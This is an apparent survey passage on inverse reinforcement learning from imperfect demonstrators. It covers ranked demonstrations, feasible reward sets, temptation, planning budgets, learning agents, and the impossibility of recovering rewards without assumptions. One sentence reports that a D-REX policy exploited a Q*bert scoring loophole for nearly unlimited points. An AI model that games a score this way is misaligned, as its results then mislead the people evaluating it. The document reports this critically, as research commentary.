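Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It learns from demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. If laps with three crashes, two crashes and one crash are ranked in that order, a reward function that penalises crashes fits the ranking. That function also gives a higher score to a lap with no crashes, even though nobody demonstrated one.

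T-REX uses a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of a trajectory. It adds up the rewards and applies the Boltzmann rule to the totals of two trajectories:

P(trajectory 2 ranks above trajectory 1) = e^(total for 2) ÷ (e^(total for 1) + e^(total for 2))

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the ranking as well as possible. A second program then learns by trial and error to maximise the resulting reward.

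Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained programs ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the games, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout. When paid workers compared videos of the games instead, their judgements matched the true scores for only 63 to 88 percent of pairs, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When the demonstrations came from novice human players and were ranked by true score, T-REX clearly beat the best one in three of five games.

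Extrapolation sometimes failed badly. In the game Hero, T-REX scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. A ranking shows which demonstrations are better but not why, so the learned reward may include anything that happens to accompany success.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a human ranking. Their method, D-REX, copies the demonstrator's policy and then makes the copy act at random for a growing share of the time. It ranks the noisier versions lower, on the assumption that more randomness makes behaviour worse, and passes the ranking to T-REX. The resulting policy beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In one of the eight, Q*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited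 points, so its score there is doubtful evidence that it learned what the demonstrator was trying to do.

The D-REX paper also proves that the new policy will outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible performance exceeds an amount that grows with the error in the learned reward. If that reward is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, and each later step counts for 99 percent as much as the one before, the shortfall must exceed 2 × 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, plus a term for how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's. Poor demonstrators therefore leave more room for improvement, but the observer still has to learn an accurate reward from them.

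### Feasible reward sets

A ranking is no use when several people are equally good at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, deal with this case by first keeping every reward function that is consistent with the demonstrations, instead of fitting a single one. For each demonstrator, the observer declares a bound, ε, on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour:

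best achievable reward − demonstrator's reward ≤ ε

Each bound rules out some reward functions. The feasible reward set contains those that satisfy all the bounds. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be at least zero and to add up to 1.

The hurried worker orders A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.4, the worker gets 0.52 on average, which is 0.08 less than always ordering A would bring. If the values are reversed, the worker gets 0.48, which is 0.12 less than always ordering B would bring. A bound of 0.2 on this shortfall allows both possibilities, so the observer can't rank the meals. A bound of 0.1 rules out the reversed values but still allows a slighter preference for B. Equal values satisfy any bound, because neither order could then be a mistake.

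The method mainly assumes that the declared bounds are correct. If the worker really values B at 0.6, a bound of 0.1 excludes the truth. The method doesn't assume that errors are random, so a person may make the same mistake every time, as long as the total loss stays within the bound.

If the bounds are correct, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible reward functions or removes the true one. Kim and colleagues also prove limits on how misleading the remaining reward functions can be, measured by how far the truly best behaviour falls short under any of them. The limit is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small bound. It can also be small when every demonstrator is poor, if every seriously wrong reward function is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's bound. This requires bounds close to the demonstrators' real shortfalls.

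In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, each knowing only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the truly best behaviour's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems from the work of five simulated demonstrators, who could each use only one of five calculation tools. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average. A model trained with maximum-entropy IRL did so 32 percent of the time, worse than the 50 percent that a model giving every answer the same score would achieve.

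The researchers designed the demonstrators in these experiments, but an observer of real people will rarely know the right bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them gradually while checking performance on separate data. The set also usually contains many reward functions, so they choose the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline they assume is much worse, such as random behaviour.

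### Repeated mistakes in one direction

Kim and colleagues observe that methods which fit a reward by making the observed behaviour as probable as possible tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it isn't best.

Suppose the office worker prefers B but, when hurried, usually takes the first meal on the list, which is always A. The worker orders A 80 percent of the time. After 100 orders, the observer estimates log-odds of about 1.39 in favour of A, with a standard error of 0.25. After 10,000 orders, the standard error is 0.025. The extra data makes the observer more confident of a preference the worker doesn't have. A separate beta for hurried choices doesn't help, because the observer would still infer a preference for A at any beta above zero. Setting beta to zero would avoid the mistake, but the observer would then learn nothing from the orders.

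Ranked demonstrations can have the same problem. If D-REX copied this worker, the copy would also favour the first meal. Adding random choices would make the copy pick that meal less often. D-REX ranks noisier versions lower, so the learned reward would favour the first meal too. Having a person rank the demonstrations avoids this only if that person doesn't share the habit.

Inference with feasible reward sets can work when different people make different mistakes. But if all the demonstrators always take the first meal, their choices are all optimal under a reward function that values only the first meal. No bound can exclude that reward function, and choosing the one that best separates the demonstrators from random behaviour would favour it. An observer needs a model of the habit to recover the preference for B from such choices.

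## Modelling limited planning, temptation and learning

A student works through the night to finish a paper and still misses the deadline. The student surely didn't want to lose sleep and finish late. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) uses this case to illustrate the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who treats the mistake as random noise can't correct for it, because noise could also mean that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. To correct for the mistake, the observer needs a model of the particular way people err. Researchers usually assume such a model, though some have tried to learn it from data.

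Suppose that on a share h of days the office worker takes the first meal on the list out of habit, and on the other days reads the whole menu and picks A with probability p. The worker then orders A with probability h + (1 − h)p when A is listed first, and (1 − h)p when B is. If the observed shares are 80 percent and 10 percent, h is the difference, 0.7, and p is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or one third, so the worker usually chooses B after reading the menu.

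This works only because the order of the menu changed. If A always came first, choosing A 80 percent of the time would fit a habit of 0.7 with a preference for B just as well as no habit with a preference for A. In more elaborate models too, the observer needs situations in which the limit matters to different degrees to separate it from a preference.

### Temptation and hyperbolic discounting

People usually give less weight to rewards that come later. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction. Hyperbolic discounting, which fits human choices better, uses a different formula:

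value now = value on arrival ÷ (1 + kd)

Under hyperbolic discounting, a sum A received after a delay d is worth A ÷ (1 + kd) today, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. With k at 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 110 ÷ 2 = 55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth 110 ÷ 32 = 3.44, and $100 in 30 days is worth 100 ÷ 31 = 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, they take the $100 instead. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

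Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people who discount hyperbolically. A naive planner expects to keep to today's plan. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts giving in, and plans around it. In the model, both calculate the value of an action in the same way:

value of an action at delay d = its utility ÷ (1 + kd) + expected value of what follows, at delay d + 1

Naive and sophisticated planners differ in how they predict their own later choices. The naive planner assumes that the later self will weigh the options as they look from today, at delay d + 1. The sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero, because for the later self that moment will be the present.

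Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the reversal with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. With k at 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16 ÷ 2 + 30 ÷ 3 = 1 at the first step, so a naive planner joins. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30 ÷ 2 = −1, so the planner doesn't exercise. A sophisticated planner would foresee this and never join, so they would look like someone who gets no benefit from exercise. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that even complete knowledge of how such a person behaves usually leaves too many possible reward functions to work out which policy would be best for them.

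### The restaurant grid

Evans and colleagues test their model on a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice, a diner, takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the cafe.

Discounting explains both routes. For example, suppose donuts are worth 6 on arrival, the cafe is worth 10, k is 1, and delay is measured in steps.

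| Destination | Steps | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 6 | 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86 |
| Farther donut shop | 7 | 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| Cafe, past the farther donut shop | 9 | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.00 |
| Cafe, by the longer route | 10 | 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91 |

Alice is naive and sets off on the short route to the cafe. At the turning for the donut shop, donuts are one step away and worth 6 ÷ 2 = 3, while the cafe is three steps away and worth 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so she turns off. Beth is sophisticated and knows that she would turn off for donuts on the short route, so that route is worth only 0.75 to her and she takes the longer one. If the longer route were closed, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop.

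A perfect planner would never take Alice's route, but would either go to the nearer shop for donuts or keep walking to the cafe. An observer who allows for naive planning can still use her route to set limits on how much she values the cafe. If donuts are worth 6 to her and k is 1, the cafe must be worth more than 8.6, or she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and less than 12, or she would have resisted the donuts. If a perfect planner had walked to the cafe, the observer would have learned only a lower limit on its value. A bias can therefore make behaviour more informative if the observer models it correctly.

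### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

The observer doesn't know k, or whether Alice is naive, or what she believes about opening hours. Evans and colleagues therefore compute a joint posterior over everything at once:

P(utilities, beliefs, type, k, noise | actions) ∝ P(actions | utilities, beliefs, type, k, noise) × P(utilities, beliefs, type, k, noise)

The type is naive, sophisticated or non-discounting, and a Boltzmann parameter like beta sets the noise. The program starts by giving every combination on a grid of values equal probability, then gives more weight to combinations under which the observed route was likely.

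The posterior has to be joint because what we can infer from the route about each unknown depends on the others. Beth's detour suggests that she likes noodles if she believed the closed noodle shop was open, but it contains no information about noodles if she knew it was closed. A high value for the cafe explains the detour only if k is also high, since a person with mild temptations could have walked past the donuts.

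In one example, the same diner eats at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to reach the cafe. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe, although counting choices would favour donuts.

An example with invented numbers shows how one visit to the cafe can outweigh two to the donut shop. Suppose a diner who prefers the cafe but is easily tempted would make each donut visit with probability 0.6 and take the detour to the cafe with probability 0.5. A diner who prefers donuts would make each donut visit with probability 0.9 and take the detour only by mistake, with probability 0.15. The three days then have probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 if the diner prefers the cafe and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.12 if the diner prefers donuts. If both preferences were equally likely at the start, the probability that the diner prefers the cafe is now about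 60 percent. If mistakes are half as common, it rises to 75 percent. Evans and colleagues likewise found that the probability rose above 0.59 when they lowered the prior probability of high noise. A model without temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

The figure of 0.59 is close to even, so the example is better evidence that counting choices is unreliable than that the person prefers the cafe. The conclusion also depends on what "prefers" means. The model defines a person's preferences as their utilities before discounting, which in effect favours what they want when planning the route over what they want when standing outside the donut shop. Bernheim's doubts about privileging long-range plans apply fully here. Even in the model, the person ranks donuts first at the moment they reach the turning.

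### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against those of ordinary people. In the first experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the diner liked the cafe and then rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. The highest-rated explanations were giving in to temptation and avoiding it.

In the second experiment, people had no such evidence and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. The three leading explanations for each route were the same for the model and the people. Both ranked false beliefs (Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop) and ordinary preferences (she liked the farther one better) above temptation. Temptation explains the routes only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, so it is a less probable explanation when nothing else is known about the diner.

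In the third experiment, 54 percent of the 50 people who saw the three restaurant visits inferred a preference for the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is not clearly a majority. The experiments show that the model's inferences about a familiar situation roughly match people's. Because the diners were imaginary, there were no true preferences to test the model against, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

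The model suits choices between something pleasant now and something better later, such as spending and saving. It needs records of the same options at short and long delays. The most useful evidence is a step that only a sophisticated planner would take, such as setting oneself a deadline or locking savings away. Signs of a poor fit are a high noise estimate or changes of mind unrelated to delay. If the inferred preference changes a lot when k or the starting probabilities change a little, the data don't distinguish temptation from what the person prefers.

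### Limited computation

A person may also miss the best option because finding it takes too much thought. The Boltzmann rule can't represent this, because it bases the chance of choosing an option on the options' values and not on how hard those values are to work out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes a person in a maze who heads for an orange star when the path to it is easy to find. When the path is harder to find, but no longer than the easy one, the person heads for a less valuable blue star instead.

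Their model gives each decision a budget, the number of steps for which the person runs some planning procedure before acting. The observer chooses the procedure but doesn't see the budget, and so adds up the possibilities:

P(action) = the sum over n of P(budget is n) × P(action after n steps of planning)

The observer then looks for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most probable. A separate calculation for every budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use procedures that improve an answer step by step. A single run of 100 steps then also gives the results for every smaller budget.

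Suppose a worker likes C best, then B, then A, but often reads only part of a menu that lists A, B and C in that order. The worker reads one line on 60 percent of days, two lines on 30 percent and all three on 10 percent, and always picks the best meal they have read about. They therefore order A 60 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. An observer using the Boltzmann rule would infer the reverse of the true ranking. If the menu listed C first, the worker would order C every day, and an observer with a budget model could work out that the worker often stops reading early.

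Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on five simulated people in mazes with five exits, who planned between 1 and 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44 percent of their moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. It recovered their planning budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. The method therefore inferred planning limits more accurately than preferences, even though the assumed model had generated the data.

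Jacob and colleagues used about 6 million moves by human chess players on the website Lichess to learn how players evaluate positions. They then used a smaller set of about 74,000 moves to estimate players' budgets, meaning the number of positions a player searched before moving.

| Model of chess players | Next moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Copies typical moves, with no search | 42.06% |
| Same amount of search for everyone | 43.64% |
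| Trust in search over first impressions varies with player's rating | 43.77% |
| Amount of search varies with player's rating | 44.17% |

Most of the improvement came from including search at all. The last two models differed by 0.40 percentage points, or about 48 of the 12,040 test moves. The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents and in games with more time on the clock, as one would expect if they measure thinking. But chess players want to win, and Jacob and colleagues had fixed the values of positions before estimating the budgets. The experiment therefore supports inferring a limit when the goal is known, but doesn't test whether the method can separate the limit from an unknown preference.

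A budget model is a good choice when people make many mistakes on hard problems and few on easy ones. It needs many decisions of varying difficulty and a plausible assumption about how people plan. The model is suspect if the estimated budget stays the same when people get more time, or if someone solves the hard problems but fails the easy ones, since no budget explains that pattern.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

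The same person may look far ahead on an empty road and only a moment ahead when a car approaches. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, describe a method that allows for this. It has two stages:

1. The method learns one reward function for a person, together with several policies that differ in how far they look ahead. Each policy adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps and uses a rough learned estimate for everything later.
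2. With the reward and policies fixed, a small neural network learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. It learns this from what the person actually did.

The predicted behaviour is a weighted mixture of the policies:

P(action in a situation) = the sum over depths of P(depth in that situation) × P(action under the policy with that depth)

Kim, Jeong and colleagues applied the method to two computer tasks. In one, 52 people crossed busy roads under a 30-second limit, for a total of 5,803 rounds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway, in 4,089 rounds that another team had recorded. The pedestrian policies looked 2 to 10 steps ahead, and the driving policies 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table gives the percentage of actions each model predicted correctly on maps and traffic scenes that were not in its training data.

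| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited foresight | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Depth varies between rounds but not within them | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Copies actions without learning a reward | 68.9 | 79.4 |

Varying the planning depth with the situation added 3.7 points over a fixed depth for pedestrians and 6.4 for drivers. The third and fourth models use the same policies, so the difference between them comes from adjusting the depth within a round, not from extra flexibility.

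The last row shows that drivers kept the same speed and lane about 79 percent of the time, so a rule that always predicted "no change" would have beaten every model that learns a reward. A fairer comparison is to have the models do the task themselves and see how closely they behave like people. In the crossing task, the standard model stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than people did, and the new model 4.9 points less often.

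Changing the planner also changed the model's explanation of waiting. The learned reward was higher for stepping forward than for standing still in all ten kinds of situation compared, although people waited more often than they advanced in six of them. In the model, much of the waiting therefore comes from how people plan, not from a liking for it. This explanation is plausible for somebody crossing a road, but unproven. Kim, Jeong and colleagues warn against treating the learned reward as the person's true reward or using it in an environment that works differently.

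The inferred depth also needs careful interpretation. Policies of every depth would choose the same actions if their estimates of later rewards were perfect, so "depth" partly measures how much a policy relies on a rough estimate. When the researchers simulated pedestrians whose depth changed by a known amount near vehicles, the method ranked them well, with a correlation of 0.90 between true and recovered changes. But choices that only become noisier near a vehicle can look like a change of depth. For the real drivers, repeated training runs on the same data were inconsistent about whose depth changed most, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.28.

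The method suits fast, continuous tasks with a detailed record of each situation. It needs a lot of data, and each pedestrian contributed between 85 and 146 rounds. An observer should distrust the inferred depths if they change from one training run to the next, or if weights that ignore the situation predict just as well. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest a direct test, putting the same person under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth changes.

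### People who are still learning

All these models assume that the person already knows how good the options are, or has fixed beliefs about them. Someone new to a city or a streaming service is still learning how good the options are. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices. The person experiences the reward after each choice, but the observer sees only the choices. The answer depends on what the observer assumes about how the person learns.

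The weaker assumption is that the learner has no regret in the long run. Regret has an exact meaning here:

regret after T choices = T × reward of the best option − total reward received

A no-regret learner's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Suppose the best lunch is worth 1 and every other lunch 0.5. A worker who orders badly 10 times in the first 100 days has a regret of 5, or 0.05 a day. If they have ordered badly 30 times in total by day 1,000, their regret is 15, or 0.015 a day.

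An observer can do nearly as well as this learner by always assuming that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on that assumption exceeds the limit on the learner's regret by at most 1. With several situations, the observer copies the learner's latest choice in each, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

But the observer can't learn how good the other options are. Somebody who orders A every day has no regret whether A is the only good meal or all the meals are equally good. Any guess at the meals' values will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, however many days the observer watches. If A sells out, an assistant has no basis for choosing among the other meals.

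The stronger assumption is that the learner follows the Boltzmann rule at every stage, using estimated values that become accurate over time. The learner keeps choosing worse options occasionally, so the observer can convert each option's share of the choices so far into values, as in the earlier examples with one known beta.

Early experiments distort the shares, but their effect fades. Suppose somebody values tea at 1 more than coffee, picks at random for the first 100 drinks and then follows the Boltzmann rule with beta at 1. The observer would estimate the difference at 0.47 after 200 drinks, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in general the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the learner's does. This guarantee requires the observer to know beta and the learner to have tried every option, and it is weak for options the learner rarely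 picks.

| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Learner converging to Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Guaranteed | Conjectured bound |
| How often the learner will eventually choose each option | Impossible | Conjectured bound |
| The value of every option | Impossible | Guaranteed |

The conjectured bounds would not weaken when some options are rarely chosen. Accurate values already identify the best option, so the only open question in that row is how quickly the observer can find it.

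The choice between the two assumptions depends on what the observer needs. The no-regret assumption is enough for recommending a favourite again, and it allows many ways of learning. Ranking the alternatives requires something like the Boltzmann assumption, which is demanding because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a person with limited powers of planning may never work out the values exactly. Both assumptions fail if the person's tastes change along the way, which shows up as a pattern of choices that never settles.

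### What a learner's changes of mind reveal

Both methods rely on the learner improving and treat the early mistakes as a nuisance. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that the mistakes can be useful if the observer also sees the outcome of each choice. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the buttons are equivalent, so the expert's choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer. A beginner who presses the left button, gets an apple and presses left again probably likes apples.

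In simulations on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, a learner could reveal more than an experienced demonstrator when both chose rather randomly (beta = 2), but the experienced demonstrator revealed more when beta was 10.

An observer who mistook a learner for an expert with a fixed policy initially gave the true reward function a probability of 4 percent, and had barely raised it after watching 181 attempts. Getting the details of the learning wrong hurt the inference much less. In one case, the probability of the true reward function reached at least 20 percent under most of the learning rules that the observer might have assumed. The learners were simulated, and nobody has shown that people update their habits by the same rules.

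The errors were worst for the earliest attempts, so an observer can check for learning by fitting a model that assumes fixed behaviour to a person's early and later attempts separately. If the inferred preferences differ, the person was probably still learning. The observer can then either model the learning, which requires a record of choices and outcomes from the first attempt, or let people practise before recording starts. Letting them practise is simpler, but the record will then lack their changes of mind and any evidence about options they tried early and gave up.

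## Checking what behaviour cannot settle and what a wrong model costs

Temptation, limited reading and unfinished learning can all explain the same odd choice, and they often imply different preferences. More data will not always show which explanation is right. Before relying on an inferred preference, an observer needs to know how much of it came from the assumed model of how the person chooses, and how much damage a wrong model could do.

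### What stays open when the planner is known

Even if the observer knows exactly how the person plans, behaviour does not fix the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes what is left over. An observer can give every situation a number, called a potential, and change the reward for each step as follows without changing what the person does:

new reward = old reward + γ × potential of the situation the step leads to − potential of the situation it starts from

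Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Suppose a commuter has a γ of 0.9, and an observer assigns a potential of 1,000 to the cafe on one route and zero to everywhere else. The new reward function adds 900 for entering the cafe and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Because the penalty comes a step later, it is discounted to 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. This cancels the bonus, so the commuter takes the same route as before.

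The ranking of whole trips also stays the same, so this ambiguity doesn't matter if you only want to compare trips. But it's a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the inferred reward for a single step.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The ambiguity is far worse when the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is short:

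1. Let π be everything the person would do, in every possible situation.
2. Let p be a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.
3. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R.

Watching the person for longer can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows everything the person would ever do.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations, which fit any behaviour but give no insight into the person. The table applies them to the office worker who orders meal A with two minutes to choose and meal B with twenty, and adds a more sensible explanation for comparison.

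| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What an assistant should order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker wants nothing | Orders A in two minutes and B in twenty, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Anything |
| The worker wants exactly what they do | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for A when hurried and for B when not, otherwise 0 | Whatever the worker would have ordered |
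| The worker hates exactly what they do | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for A when hurried and for B when not, otherwise 0 | Anything else |
| The worker prefers B but reads only the first line when hurried | Takes the best meal they have read about | Higher for B than for A | B |

All four explanations predict every order correctly, including orders that nobody has observed yet.

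An assistant has no safe fallback either. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the assistant must order one of two meals, each worth anything from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, when it orders a meal worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Tossing a coin would give an average regret of 1 in that case, and no other rule has a lower worst-case regret.

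### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing, and argue that it favours the wrong explanations:

- Any explanation that fits the behaviour also contains it, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it.
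- A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three degenerate explanations. The degenerate explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation that fits.
- A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include the size of each such effect.

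Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last step but do not prove it. Their argument about the opposite reward function is firmer. If we reverse the sign of every reward R in a sensible explanation, and use a planner that reverses the signs back before applying the original planner p, the behaviour stays the same because (−p)(−R) = p(R). The program is longer by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to choose between the two explanations. For example, a worker who prefers B and picks the best meal they have read about makes the same choices as a worker who prefers A and picks the worst.

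Both arguments depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers need only short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

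A small difference between programming languages can matter a lot. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra binary digit in a program halves the probability of the explanation it encodes. If a language needed ten more digits to describe a planner that seeks the worst outcome than one that seeks the best, the rule would favour the planner that seeks the best by about 1,000 to 1. But whoever chose that language would have built in the assumption that people pursue what they want, and the result would come from that assumption rather than from simplicity.

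### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake.

In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, so the better hand will take the money. She may want to win and judge from her cards that she will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call therefore fits two exactly opposite reward functions. Most people would try to tell them apart by looking at what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but this test works only if she wants the same thing each time and is not trying to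 fail.

Few people would dispute those two weak assumptions, but others are more contested. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and that some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

How strong an observer's assumptions must be depends on the conclusion they want to draw. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person can depart from the observer's model before the inferred reward function becomes misleading. Suppose the observer uses the Boltzmann choice rule, and in every situation the person takes each action some of the time but the best one most often. The inferred reward function will then identify the best actions correctly, whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow. So if the office worker orders the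 meal they like best more often than any other, the observer will get the favourite right.

Ranking everything else correctly requires much more, because the observer's model can be wrong only about beta. An observer who assumes a perfect planner does not have this margin for error. Even the weaker guarantee fails if the worker usually takes the first meal on the list out of habit.

### Learning the biases from data

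An observer could try to learn how people err rather than guess. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces behaviour. Once it imitates a person's planning, the observer can infer the person's rewards by adjusting the reward function until the network's behaviour matches the person's.

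This can't work without assumptions, because of the impossibility result. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. That alone doesn't rule out a person who seeks the worst outcome, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and then the method adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.
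- The observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The network learns the person's planning from those tasks, and the observer uses it to infer the rewards in the others.

They tested the methods on 12 kinds of simulated person, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners and people who misjudged risks, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table gives the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function.

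| Source of the planner | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed to follow the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

Learning the planner therefore beat assuming the wrong one, but only with one of the extra assumptions. The network also introduced its own errors, because it only approximates planning. When the person was a perfect planner, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the share from about 87 to 98 percent. The exact calculation also did better for hyperbolic discounters without noise, even though it ignored their bias (96 to 97 percent, against 91 to 92 for the network trained on known rewards).

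But the exact calculation collected less than 9 percent for a person whose only fault was Boltzmann noise, while the learned planners collected about 91 percent. In these simulations, ignoring a mild bias did less harm than approximating the planning, and ignoring noise did far more harm. Shah and colleagues also point out that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would weaken the assumption shared by all their methods.

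### When inference is worse than none

Some wrong models do only slight damage, but mistakes about the choice set can reverse a conclusion, and assuming too high a beta makes an observer overconfident. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured the damage from treating a biased person as merely noisy. They simulated people with eight kinds of imperfection, including short-sightedness, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and Boltzmann noise. In one set of tests, the observer saw up to 30 actions and updated its probabilities for 64 possible reward functions.

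The score was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. An observer who gives all 64 reward functions the same probability has a log loss of ln 64 = 4.16. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as Boltzmann choosers, the result could be worse than keeping the starting probabilities, because the observer had become confident in the wrong answer.

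For example, a person on a grid with two prizes may plan too few steps ahead to notice the farther one. They will walk to the nearer prize however much the other is worth. An observer who assumes they considered both will conclude that the farther prize isn't much better, and will grow more confident each time the person makes the same choice.

When the observer had the right model of the person, it often learned more from biased behaviour than from perfect behaviour. Given enough data, some degree of every imperfection except a distorted sense of gains and losses made people more informative than a perfect planner.

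Chan and colleagues explain this with a car that has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whether or not they care much about speed, so the manoeuvre reveals almost nothing about that preference. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but pulls off the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot. An observer who knows the driver plans only three steps ahead can therefore learn how much the driver cares about speed.

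This test had four possible reward functions, so an observer who had learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. The loss was 1.383 for the driver who planned seven steps ahead and 0.690 for the one who planned three. A loss of 0.690 is about ln 2, as if the observer had narrowed the four possibilities to two.

The observer didn't always need the exact model. It often did better than the Boltzmann assumption even when it knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. However, all the people in these tests were simulated and had only one bias each, while a real person may have several at once.

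### How much a nearly correct model guarantees

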